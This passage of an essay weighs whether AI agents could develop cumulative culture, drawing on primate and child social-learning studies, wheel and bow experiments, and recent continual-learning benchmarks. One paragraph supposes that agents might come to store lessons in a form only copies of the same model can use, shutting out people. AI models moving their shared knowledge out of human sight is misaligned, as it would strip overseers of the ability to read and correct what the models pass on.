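Independent tests are less encouraging. A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning from them, so *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) hides a pattern in each of its six subject areas that a model can't know from training. Only a system that uses its earlier experience can improve. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents five series of 100 tasks, lets them write and revise their own skills as they go, and compares their results with those of agents that do each task separately. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested eleven versions of leading models, which could keep notes but not change their parameters, on long sequences of realistic work. It concluded that continual learning remained a key challenge.

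Culture also requires agents to learn from one another. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a shared store of experience that many different agents add to and draw on, intended to make the whole population more capable over time. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents gained from the experience of other people's agents, especially when they had no relevant experience of their own, but a larger pool of memories did not necessarily help. *MemCo* (2026) also notes that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's situation. The closest parallel to a new generation inheriting a culture is an experiment in *OpenKAGE* (2026), where researchers moved one group's accumulated knowledge and skills into a newly started group. Cumulative culture would require many such handovers, with improvements at each one.

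Agents in 2026 have some culture, but they haven't crossed a threshold like the human one. If they did, the jump would probably be smaller than it was for humans, because people already collect what AIs get right and train better models on it. Suppose a company trains a new model twice a year, and its agents learn to pass on their lessons every night. A lesson would then reach other agents up to about 180 times sooner. The growth of knowledge would speed up by less than that, because most nights would bring only minor lessons and some lessons would be wrong. But the speed-up could be large in fields where agents can quickly tell which lessons are right.

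Better models may also get more out of the same notes. A set of personal notes on AI research, jc-aiwiki, reports an Anthropic test on the card game *Slay the Spire* in which memory helped Claude Fable 5 about three times as much as it helped Claude Opus 4.8. One game is weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, a more intelligent AI would have a greater capacity for culture, as Yudkowsky's reply requires.

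Who can take part in this culture may matter more than how fast it grows. When agents write their notes in ordinary language, people can read them, delete bad advice and give the rest to a rival company's AI. Chimpanzees can't do this with a human library. But agents might come to store what they learn in a form that only copies of the same model can use, which would shut out both people and rival AIs.

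## What the capacity for culture consists of

Defenders of the argument from chimpanzees expect a more intelligent AI to be better at culture too. That follows if the capacity for culture is mostly intelligence, but researchers who study apes and children disagree about whether it is. Some think people learn from one another so well because they are generally intelligent. Tomasello, who compared culture to a ratchet, thinks humans evolved special social abilities for it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people learn much of the capacity from other people, the way they learn to read.

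### Intelligence applied to other people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A common explanation is that all the tests draw on one general ability, which psychologists call general intelligence. If other primates also have such an ability and use it to learn from each other, the species that learn most from others should also show the most intelligence in other ways.

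Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, checked this by searching more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of research for reports of social learning, innovation, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food. They corrected the counts for how much scientists had studied each species. Across 62 primate species the five counts tended to rise and fall together, and a single factor explained 65 per cent of the variation. Species that scored high on this factor usually had larger brains and did better in laboratory tests of learning. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out the great apes, so it doesn't depend on observers' readiness to see intelligence in chimpanzees.

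Heyes's *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, a summary of her 2018 book, gives a reason to expect this pattern. She argues that most social learning uses the same mental processes as learning on one's own. For example, red-footed tortoises live solitary lives in the wild, yet they learn well from social cues in the laboratory. They are unlikely to have evolved a special ability to learn from other tortoises, since they rarely meet any.

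*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) explains why intelligence and social learning might evolve together. A large brain uses a lot of energy and slows an animal's development, so it is worth having only if the animal uses it to gain useful skills. An animal that must discover everything alone may never find those skills, while one that can watch its mother is much more likely to benefit from a bigger brain. Natural selection can therefore enlarge brains more easily in species whose members learn from each other, and the larger brains then help with other problems.

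*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on two closely related species. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean orangutans. In zoos, where both live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The theory predicts this result, but the difference could have other causes.

But abilities can evolve together without being the same ability. In the primate counts, the correlation between social learning and innovation was 0.55, so differences in innovation account for only about 30 per cent of the differences in social learning. Counts from published reports are noisy, so the true correlation may be higher. Burkart and colleagues also mention that marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys at social tasks but worse at physical ones. Among individuals, the evidence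 is mixed. One study found that chimpanzees with high scores on other tasks also did well on social ones, while another found no such link in either chimpanzees or children.

Some critics doubt that the single factor measures an ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch, in another comment on Burkart and colleagues, suggest that a bigger or better-connected brain might improve many separate abilities at once, so species with such brains would do well at everything even without a general ability.

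This objection matters more for machines than for primates. If social learning and problem-solving improve together in primates because both depend on brain size, they may not improve together in software. Engineers can train a system to prove theorems without making it better at learning from others. Reader and colleagues also allow that humans may have special adaptations to culture, since their data didn't include humans.

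### The same tests for apes and children

Tomasello thinks such adaptations exist. According to *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, a review of one of his books, he believes that humans are predisposed to share intentions with others. When an experimenter pretends to struggle with a simple task, young children help eagerly, while apes help only if they get food for it.

Tomasello and his colleagues tested this view against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. If general intelligence explains the difference, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of test. If humans have special social skills that let them learn other skills from their culture, children who haven't started school should be far ahead of apes on social tests but roughly level with them on tests of understanding the physical world.

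In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a reward as its container moved, or using a stick to pull in something out of reach. Six were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying the solution to a simple problem. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

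On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68 per cent of the time and orangutans about 59 per cent. Chimpanzees beat the children at some of these tasks, including adding quantities and using a stick, but children were better at judging causes, for instance using a noise to work out where a reward was. On the social tasks, children were right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 33 to 36 per cent for the two ape species, and they did better than both species on five of the six tasks.

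The usual criticism is that a human ran every test, so the children were dealing with a member of their own species and the apes were not. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chimpanzees kept up on the physical tests, which a human also ran. But finding food under a cup requires much less understanding of the tester than reading her gaze, gestures or intentions. The apes had grown up around human carers, which probably reduced their disadvantage without removing it. A fairer comparison would also include apes learning from apes.

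Results from monkeys and birds raise a different problem for the experiment. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which got much the same results as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports something similar for ravens. Macaques and ravens may be as intelligent as chimpanzees, or perhaps the tests are not sensitive enough to show differences in general intelligence. In the second case, the tie between chimpanzees and children is weaker evidence than it seems.

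The study compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child would have easily beaten the chimpanzees at most of the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues chose younger children because ten-year-olds have had years of schooling. But two-year-olds also have immature brains, so their later gains in physical reasoning could come from brain development as well as teaching. The study is good evidence that human social skills develop early, but it doesn't show that humans have no advantage in general intelligence.

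### A puzzle box with three stages

Cumulative culture requires more than doing well on tests taken alone with an experimenter. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, therefore gave a puzzle box to whole groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and children aged three and four. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children. Two individuals could work on the box at once, and the others could watch.

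| Furthest stage reached | 35 children, 2.5 hours | 33 chimpanzees, 30 hours | Capuchins, 53 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Stage 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Stage 1 or none | 16 | 28 | All the others |

The researchers also trained four female chimpanzees to solve all three stages and returned them to their groups, but this didn't help the other chimpanzees much.

Dean and colleagues then identified three things the successful children did differently. They taught each other, always in words and sometimes also with gestures, as when one told another to push a particular button. They tended to repeat the move they had just seen another child make. They also gave each other stickers, 215 times in all. No chimpanzee or capuchin taught another or gave away food. Chimpanzee mothers were more likely to take food from their young than their young were to take it from them.

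Of the 15 children who reached stage 3, nine had received teaching, compared with one of the other 20. Eleven of the 15 had received a gift, compared with six of the others, and the figures for copying were identical to those for gifts. Every child who reached the last stage had benefited from teaching, gifts or copying.

The researchers also checked several other explanations for the animals' failure and found little support for them. Scroungers didn't seem to discourage solvers. High-ranking chimpanzees didn't keep the box to themselves, and the others didn't ignore low-ranking animals working on it. The animals also kept trying the dials and buttons after solving the first stage, so they hadn't settled for its carrot reward.

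It's unclear how much the teaching and sharing contributed to the children's success. Dean and colleagues argue that a child's own cleverness can't explain why others taught her or gave her stickers. But the children worked in groups, and all 15 who reached stage 3 came from five of the eight groups. A group with one very capable child would have had more solutions to copy, more advice to pass on and more stickers to give away, so teaching and success would go together even if the teaching helped only a little. Somebody in each group also had to find the solution first, and because every child worked in a group, the experiment doesn't show how much a child could have done alone.

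The primatologist Victoria Horner says in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* that the results don't show that chimpanzees have no cumulative culture. She thinks they can imitate and help, and may teach, but need longer to invent something and more demonstrations to learn it.

Habit may also hold chimpanzees back. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers trained chimpanzees to get a food token out of a box by a laborious method, and a high-ranking female then demonstrated an easier one. Few switched while the old method still worked well enough. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that had watched a skilled animal switched to another method. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, gave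 a similar problem to children aged three to five, and most switched when they saw a more efficient method. A chimpanzee may be able to learn an improvement without adopting it. If so, part of the capacity for culture is a willingness to change, which is different from intelligence and social skill.

### Copying needless steps

Human children also copy steps that do nothing towards the goal, a behaviour psychologists call over-imitation.

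In a 2005 experiment, Horner and the psychologist Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which was useless, and then pushed it through a hole in the front to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees tended to copy both steps. When it was transparent, they could see that the first step achieved nothing, and they mostly skipped it. The children mostly copied both steps with either box.

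Some researchers call over-imitation a strength, even though skipping useless steps, as the chimpanzees do, looks more sensible. Their reason is that many useful techniques contain steps whose purpose a learner can't see. Suppose a recipe has ten necessary steps and each learner has a 5 per cent chance of dropping any given step because it looks pointless. Only about 60 per cent of learners would keep the whole recipe. If each learner then taught one other person, only about 8 per cent of the chains would still have it after five generations. A learner who copies everything wastes some effort on useless steps but doesn't lose the recipe.

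Over-imitation would be harmful if children never stopped doing it, because nobody would improve anything. But according to *It’s not who you know*, young children decide when to copy and when to explore, often based on the situation, and they can adopt a more efficient solution to a new problem. Cumulative culture seems to need both copying and exploration, and a learner needs some way of judging when to use each.

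Heyes thinks over-imitation is better evidence of children's motivation than of their ability to imitate. She finds this broadly consistent with evidence that children learn to over-imitate because it brings rewards. A chimpanzee may be able to copy a pointless step but have no reason to.

A mind that can work out which steps matter has less need to over-imitate. A superhuman AI might therefore improve a recipe that people only repeat, but it might also trust its own judgement too much and drop a step whose function it hadn't understood.

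### Skills that people learn from people

Heyes agrees with Tomasello that humans have special social skills, but she thinks children build them from experience with other people rather than inheriting them in their genes. She calls these skills "cognitive gadgets" and includes among them imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking.

Heyes uses reading as her model case. A literate adult's brain has specialized machinery for turning print into speech. Genes can't have evolved to build it, because writing is only five or six thousand years old. Children develop it through lessons, practice and correction. She suggests that other mental abilities develop in a similar way, but that we mistake them for instincts because almost every child acquires them.

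Imitation is a good test because it is harder than it looks. When a boy watches a man put his hands behind his back, the sight is nothing like what the boy will see or feel when he does it himself. One theory is that babies are born with a mechanism that matches the two. Heyes thinks they learn the matches one at a time. A child connects the look of an action with the feeling of doing it when she watches her own hand move, looks in a mirror, or plays with adults who copy her.

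She offers several kinds of evidence. People usually imitate robots less readily than they imitate other people, but this difference disappears after they spend a short time moving in sync with a robot that makes the same movements. People who have watched a sequence of key presses can reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions, but not with their thumbs or with their hands crossed. This is easier to explain if they have learned particular connections than if they have a general device for copying actions. A large study also found no sign that newborns imitated any of the 11 gestures it tested.

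Heyes admits that training studies support her theory only indirectly. They show that experience can change imitation, not that experience created it. Her critics also point to evidence that genes affect how well people imitate and understand other minds. The theory allows for some genetic effect, but strong and specific genetic effects would count against it.

If children learn these skills from culture, why don't chimpanzees brought up in human homes learn them too? Heyes answers that humans inherit what she calls a starter kit. We are more tolerant of each other than other apes are, and more eager for social rewards. From birth we pay special attention to faces and voices. We probably also learn associations faster than other apes and have better working memory and self-control. Each difference is fairly small, but together they keep a child close to people who can teach her and help her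 learn from them.

Her theory is therefore more favourable to Yudkowsky than it first appears. Part of the starter kit is greater general learning ability, which an AI might have in abundance. The rest comes from exposure to human culture, which AI developers can supply. But Heyes says children acquire these skills through long interactions with feedback and encouragement, so reading about them might not be enough.

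*The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Birch and Heyes, 2020) goes further, proposing that fast, cumulative cultural evolution is itself largely a product of culture. On this view, people can become better at culture without any change in their genes, as they did when they learned to read. That weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a person couldn't adopt the improvements an AI made to its own mind. The claim is probably true of a new algorithm for the cortex, but if AIs invented better ways of learning or teaching that a human brain could also use, people might learn those.

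### Animals that learned what they couldn't invent

The stricter definition of cumulative culture requires behaviour that no individual could invent alone. Two studies published in March 2024 suggest that other animals can at least learn such behaviour.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports that untrained bees learned from trained ones how to open a box that required two steps. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that chimpanzees that had failed to invent a skill could learn it from others that had been shown how.

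These results count against the idea that only humans can learn things from others that they couldn't discover alone. They also show that such learning doesn't take much intelligence, since bumblebees can do it. But people supplied the invention in both experiments, and a culture accumulates only if its own members keep making improvements.

Chimpanzees don't always learn what people show them, either. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that researchers tried six ways of teaching four chimpanzees to make stone flakes, and none learned. Four animals is a small sample, and the teachers were again human.

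Some researchers think wild chimpanzees already have modest cumulative cultures. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's case for this view. Neighbouring populations share basic techniques, and some seem to have added to them, for example with ways of getting honey from underground nests. Nobody watched these techniques develop, so researchers infer their history from how the techniques differ between populations today.

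If other animals have a little cumulative culture, human culture must be special in some other way. The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman have proposed that it is distinctive because it is open-ended. In their view, animal cultures can also accumulate changes, but only within narrow limits, while there seems to be no limit to what human culture can come to include. *The transition from animal to human culture* makes a similar contrast, though it holds that animal traditions generally don't improve at all.

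Derex (2022) argues in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* that human culture is open-ended because people keep finding new effects to exploit. Some cultural progress makes better use of effects that people already exploit. Archers, for example, might try different woods until their bows shoot further. Such improvements eventually run out, because a bent piece of wood can store only so much energy. Other progress comes from finding new effects, as when people discovered that burning powder could throw a projectile.

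This makes faithful copying look less important than it did in Lewis and Laland's simulation. Chimpanzees might copy well enough and still stop progressing because they never find the next effect. Intelligence might help a good deal in finding new effects, although researchers disagree about how much understanding technological progress requires. An AI could also learn existing human skills very well without being better than people at finding effects nobody has noticed.

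No experiment has settled which difference matters most. In their review *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science*, Hansen and Fuentes (2026) report wide agreement that many animals have some form of culture and that human culture is distinctive. They call for closer comparisons of primate cultures, using methods from the social sciences as well as biology.

### Clever minds that learn badly from others

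If the capacity for culture is general intelligence applied to other people, then an AI far better than any person at solving the problems it is given will also be far better at learning from people, other AIs and written records. Yudkowsky's reply is then straightforward, because a superhuman mind would have more of the capacity simply by being more intelligent.

If Tomasello is right, an AI could prove hard theorems and still be bad at noticing what its colleagues don't know, or have no inclination to tell them. A million such AIs might each make the same discovery separately. Something similar happened in Dean's experiment, where one chimpanzee solved all three stages and the others gained very little from its success.

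However, some human social abilities solve problems that copies of one AI wouldn't have. A child who gives away a sticker is being generous to someone with different interests. Copies that share an aim don't need generosity, because helping another copy advances that aim just as much as helping themselves would. They also start with the same knowledge and concepts, so they can explain things to each other more easily. They would need social skills mainly to learn from everyone else, for instance to get an experienced machinist to show them techniques that aren't in any manual.

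On Heyes's account, an AI could be clever but lack the capacity for culture because nobody had taught it the relevant skills. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example, since it could not ask questions or learn from explanations. Language models are better placed, because human writing is full of people teaching, arguing and deciding whom to trust. They may pick up some of these skills, along with many needless steps, as they learn to predict the text.

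If either Tomasello or Heyes is right, superhuman intelligence alone won't produce a superhuman capacity for culture. Developers would also have to give their systems the missing skills, deliberately or through the right kind of training. They have a strong commercial reason to try, since customers will pay more for an AI that learns from the people it works with and can explain what it has found.

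## Whether technology can improve without understanding

People made good bows for thousands of years before anyone could calculate the stresses in a bent piece of wood. Cultural evolutionists think bows improved mainly because archers copied the ones that shot furthest, even when what made them better had been done by accident or for a mistaken reason. Others think bow-makers worked out what would make a bow shoot further, and that copying mostly spread what they had learned.

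Whether tools and techniques can improve without understanding affects how much a more intelligent AI could contribute to technology. If nearly all improvement comes from copying and selection, a better reasoner has little advantage, though an AI might still gain by testing more variants or testing them faster. If much of the improvement comes from reasoning, a better reasoner should add more to whatever it inherits. In the growth model from the discussion of Yudkowsky's reply, it would have a higher b, the fraction by which each generation enlarges the existing stock of knowledge.

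### Two accounts of the human niche

Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, argues that humans live by cooperating and by reasoning about cause and effect. This is their niche, which in biology means roughly an organism's role in its ecosystem. Other species defend themselves with poison, armour or speed. Natural selection needs many generations to improve these defences, but people can find a way round them within a lifetime. Their tools and traps "arise by mental design", and people adjust them when they see the results.

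Pinker's example is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognized an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance, filled it with smoke and sealed the other exits. They dug several holes without finding the animal. One man then knotted the end of a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so the others could hear where the knot was. He broke the vine off at the entrance and laid it along the ground. The men dug where it ended and found the armadillo.

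The hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest, so Pinker accepts that people learn from one another. He points out that people lose unusually little by sharing knowledge, since someone who teaches another person to fish still knows how to fish. But he thinks explanations of how the human mind evolved need not give a leading role to cultural evolution, "other than what we call 'history'".

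Boyd, Richerson and Henrich answered that humans occupy a cultural niche. *The cultural niche* gives the example of an uncle whose bow shoots further than yours. His bow is thicker, tapers less and has different plaiting to attach the sinew. Only the plaiting matters, but you copy all three features and get a better bow. If you also copy something from the best hunter in a neighbouring community, you may end up with a better bow than anyone had before, without anyone having had a new idea. Understanding would help you ignore irrelevant features such as colour, but you could improve the bow without it.

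People can improve a technology without understanding it more easily if they make small changes. When a design is already fairly good, about half of very small random changes will improve it, while a large random change will usually make it worse. Making small changes to an inherited bow is therefore much easier than designing one from scratch.

Boyd and his co-authors also describe how Inuit hunters in West Greenland improved their kayaks. The hunters couldn't shoot from them because the kayaks veered off course while they picked up and aimed their guns. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, but they were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Other hunters made small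 improvements over the next 50 years.

Both sides can use this story. Nobody planned the change that made the plate work, but Reimer knew what problem he was trying to solve and borrowed a part he had seen steady other boats.

Other cases fit the cultural account better. The Polar Inuit of Greenland lost the kayak and the bow after an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make them. The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them, and went without them until other Inuit arrived some 40 years later. In Fiji, food taboos stop pregnant women from eating fish that may contain toxins. The women share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

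People can depend on practices they couldn't reinvent or explain, even if others understood those practices while developing them. Most drivers, for example, rely on engines that they couldn't design but engineers could. To find out whether improvement needs understanding, researchers therefore have to watch a technology improve and measure what its makers understand at each stage.

### A wheel with four weights

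In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi published an experiment testing whether technology can improve without understanding. Students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels. Weights near the axle made the wheel easier to spin. Moving the top or right-hand weight outwards gave it a better start but made it harder to spin, so the fastest designs balanced the two effects.

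The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Between the first and fifth students in a chain, average speed rose by 18 per cent, from about 80 to 95 per cent of the maximum possible, which cut the time for a descent from about 29 seconds to 25. Understanding didn't improve. The first students got 4.6 of the ten predictions right and the fifth got 4.5. Random guessing among the three available answers would have given 3.3.

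In another 14 chains, students could also write a short theory for the next person. This made little difference to speed, perhaps because most of the theories were poor. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, 32 covered only one of the two effects, 18 were irrelevant and six covered both. Students who inherited a theory about one effect understood that effect better but the other one worse. They may have stopped trying the wheels that would have taught them about the other.

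According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, which cites this experiment, accumulation doesn't need accurate causal understanding, only selective copying of successful solutions. But Derex and his colleagues noticed that the students tended to put the weights where they would help, given the physics of the wheel, and thought these intuitions had certainly sped up the improvement. Each chain tried only 25 of the 20,736 wheels, so a good sense of where to look was valuable.

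The experiment therefore resembles the argument from constancy on a small scale. Understanding stayed the same while speed rose, so growing understanding can't explain the rise. Chains of students with better intuitions might still have improved the wheel faster, but the experiment didn't compare such groups. It also couldn't show how much a good theory helps, because only six students inherited one.

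### Technical reasoning

Osiurak and Reynaud (2019), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that researchers have concentrated on social skills and overlooked "technical reasoning", the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can work out that a saw will cut a board, and can imagine the cut before making it. This knowledge is mostly wordless. Nearly everyone can use a knife, but few could describe what it does in physical terms.

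They agree with Boyd and his co-authors that nobody could acquire everything needed to survive, but think people are clever enough to acquire each piece. On this view, technical reasoning makes the growth of technology possible and social learning speeds it up.

Technical reasoning may also help people copy. Osiurak and Reynaud illustrate this with made-up figures, suggesting that if Einstein explained relativity, a novice might be able to reproduce 1 per cent of it and a physics graduate student 20 per cent. If they are right, understanding helps people copy more accurately as well as invent.

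Brain studies suggest that people analyse what a tool does while they learn from others. Patients who struggle with familiar tools after damage to the left side of the brain tend to struggle with new tools too. One small area on that side is active both when healthy people think about what a tool does and when they watch someone use one. A brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, extends this finding to watching people make tools or teach toolmaking. However, brain scans can't show how much this analysis improves the tool.

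Experiments with chains of ten people provide more direct evidence. Participants built either paper aeroplanes to fly as far as possible or wire towers as tall as possible. Some could watch earlier members of the chain, while others received spoken advice. Osiurak and Reynaud report that in both conditions, the learners' scores on separate tests of technical reasoning best predicted how much performance improved along the chain. Scores on tests of how well participants understood other people's minds predicted improvement less well.

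This result matters for the argument about AI because the better people reasoned about objects, the more they got out of what they inherited. However, the participants' abilities varied only within the human range, and a person can see most of what matters in a paper aeroplane. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, also credits its participants' success partly to causal reasoning, but warns that working out how something was made becomes less plausible when its construction is hard to see.

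One of Osiurak and Reynaud's two criticisms of the wheel experiment is that it assumes people who reason about a technology must understand it fully. Beliefs can be useful even when they are partly wrong. Six-month-old babies seem to think that an object will stay up if it touches its support at all, and by nine months they also consider how its mass is distributed. A student could similarly use a half-right idea about the wheel to find a faster wheel. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the students had no understanding. But it makes the technical-reasoning theory hard to test, because almost any non-random search could then count as technical reasoning.

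The other criticism is that the test of understanding let students answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, which was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a first-hand account of the team's own version of the experiment, suggests that students expected each of the three answers to be right about equally often. A student who understood everything but chose "no difference" for a third of the pairs would score only about 6.7 out of 10. That would make an improvement in understanding look smaller but shouldn't hide it completely.

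For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues repeated the experiment in Lyon with longer tests that left out this answer. They also tested a control group with no experience of the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. Better understanding may have helped the students build faster wheels, or learning from the faster wheels they inherited may have improved their understanding.

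In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 people in 18 chains in Gothenburg. Some participants had to explain their reasoning aloud, and others inherited the previous person's two best wheels instead of the last two. Speeds followed much the same pattern as in Lille and Lyon, and the fourth person in a chain came close to the maximum in all three cities. Högberg and colleagues argue that the task records people's behaviour and can't reveal the thinking behind it. Participants also chose the positions of the weights on a computer and never handled the wheel, so they missed much of the experience a craftsman would learn from.

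Some sympathetic critics doubt that only humans have technical reasoning, or that technology can't accumulate without it. Others say the theory neglects language. But the argument from chimpanzees doesn't depend on Osiurak and Reynaud's strongest claim. Even if technology can improve without reasoning, a superhuman mind would have a large advantage if reasoning made technology improve much faster.

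### What Hadza bow-makers know

Hunters who depend on their bows for food have more reason to care about how they work than students have to care about an odd wheel. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* reports that about 400 of the more than 1,200 Hadza still live entirely by foraging.

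Bow-makers face many trade-offs. Adding wood to a bow, for instance, makes it more powerful but also puts it under more stress, so it may break. The researchers compared Hadza bow-makers' beliefs about such trade-offs with the results of experiments and engineering research. The bow-makers understood some trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. The researchers found no sign that some bow-makers knew much more than others, or that older ones knew more than younger ones.

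We might expect older bow-makers to know more if people learned why bows work by using them, and we might expect to find some experts if a few clever people worked out the principles. The results are weak evidence against both ideas, though Pinker could reply that the experts' knowledge had already spread to everyone.

The study is also about present-day bow makers, and the people who developed the design may have known things their descendants had no need to remember. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a comment on the study, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. Pinker could accept that, since he doesn't claim toolmakers understand everything. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) says the researchers plan to study which parts of bow-making are associated with causal knowledge and how people learn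 them.

A community can make bitter cassava safe to eat without knowing why each step works. But *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it to new materials or a new task.

### Searching with a theory

One person can change a bow, basket or wheel and soon see whether the change helped, which is not true of many modern technologies. Even so, people have often used modern technologies before anyone had a theory of how they worked. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before the French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Aspirin was on sale for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why, so modern medicine still relies partly on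 selection without understanding.

By contrast, the designers of the atomic bomb had no earlier, weaker atomic bombs to copy, and nobody could have arrived at one by making small changes to ordinary explosives. They trusted their physics enough not to test a complete uranium bomb before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. But the physics came from generations of earlier scientists, and checking it and producing the uranium took a huge organization.

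The new effects that Derex thinks keep human culture open-ended are also hard to reach by small changes. A spear-thrower works by leverage, while a bow also stores energy in bent wood. Someone who kept adjusting a spear-thrower would therefore end up with a better spear-thrower rather than a bow. A good theory can direct people to a new effect, although many people have found one by accident.

Pinker himself doesn't think scientific reasoning comes naturally. Untrained people's ideas about motion are closer to medieval physics than to Newton's. He thinks scientists extend everyday ideas about space and force to abstract subjects, and need institutions in which a student can contradict the head of the department. On his account, people have to learn some of their best ways of reasoning from others, which brings him closer to the cultural side, at least on science.

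A very capable mind might need less help from others. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* describes a model in which learning from others takes hold reliably only among agents of middling ability. Less able agents give each other poor information, and more able ones hardly need it. But ability in the model is relative to the difficulty of the environment, so an AI that could invent the bow alone might still need others' results to design a fusion reactor.

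How much a better theory helps depends on how good the existing one is. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 works and each takes a day to test. Someone who tests ideas at random will need about 1,000 days for each success. A scientist whose theory rules out 99 per cent of the bad ideas, and none of the good ones, will need about 11. An AI whose theory rules out 99.9 per cent will need about two. The scientist is about 90 times faster than the random tester, and the AI is between five and six times faster than the scientist. Improving the AI's theory further can at most double its pace, because every success still takes at least one test. To gain more than that, the AI would have to test faster or have more valuable ideas.

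The AI has more to gain in fields where human theories still rule out few bad ideas. It could also do worse than the scientist if its theory ruled out good ideas along with the bad, as the inherited theories in Lille may have done. Where tests take almost no time or money, as with some software, the AI may not need much of a theory, because it can try everything. Superior reasoning helps most when tests are slow or expensive, or when there is only one chance to succeed.

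## Whether culture or intelligence came first

Humans have small teeth, weak jaws and short intestines for an ape of our size. We manage with them because we cut, pound and cook food before eating it, which does some of the chewing and digestion in advance. Children learn to prepare food from other people, but the small teeth and guts are largely genetic. In a population that processed its food, a child born with a slightly smaller gut no longer went hungry, and her body spent less energy on digestion. As guts shrank over many generations, people came to depend on processed food, so learning to prepare it became even more important.

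This is an example of gene-culture coevolution, in which culture changes which genes natural selection favours, and those genes change what culture is possible. If the same process enlarged the human brain, human intelligence is partly a product of culture. The argument from chimpanzees treats intelligence as the cause of human power, but critics could reply that culture caused both.

According to the "expensive tissue hypothesis", the gut and the brain both use a lot of energy, so an ancestor with a richer diet could survive with a smaller gut and use the spare energy for a larger brain. The larger brain could then help it find or hunt better food. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key 2026), a review of the evidence, dates the first reduction of the intestines to about 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago. Convincing evidence of cooking goes back only about 780,000 years, although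 people may have used fire much earlier. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and experiments show that processing food with such tools makes it much easier to chew. Cooking therefore probably sped up a change that cutting and pounding had started.

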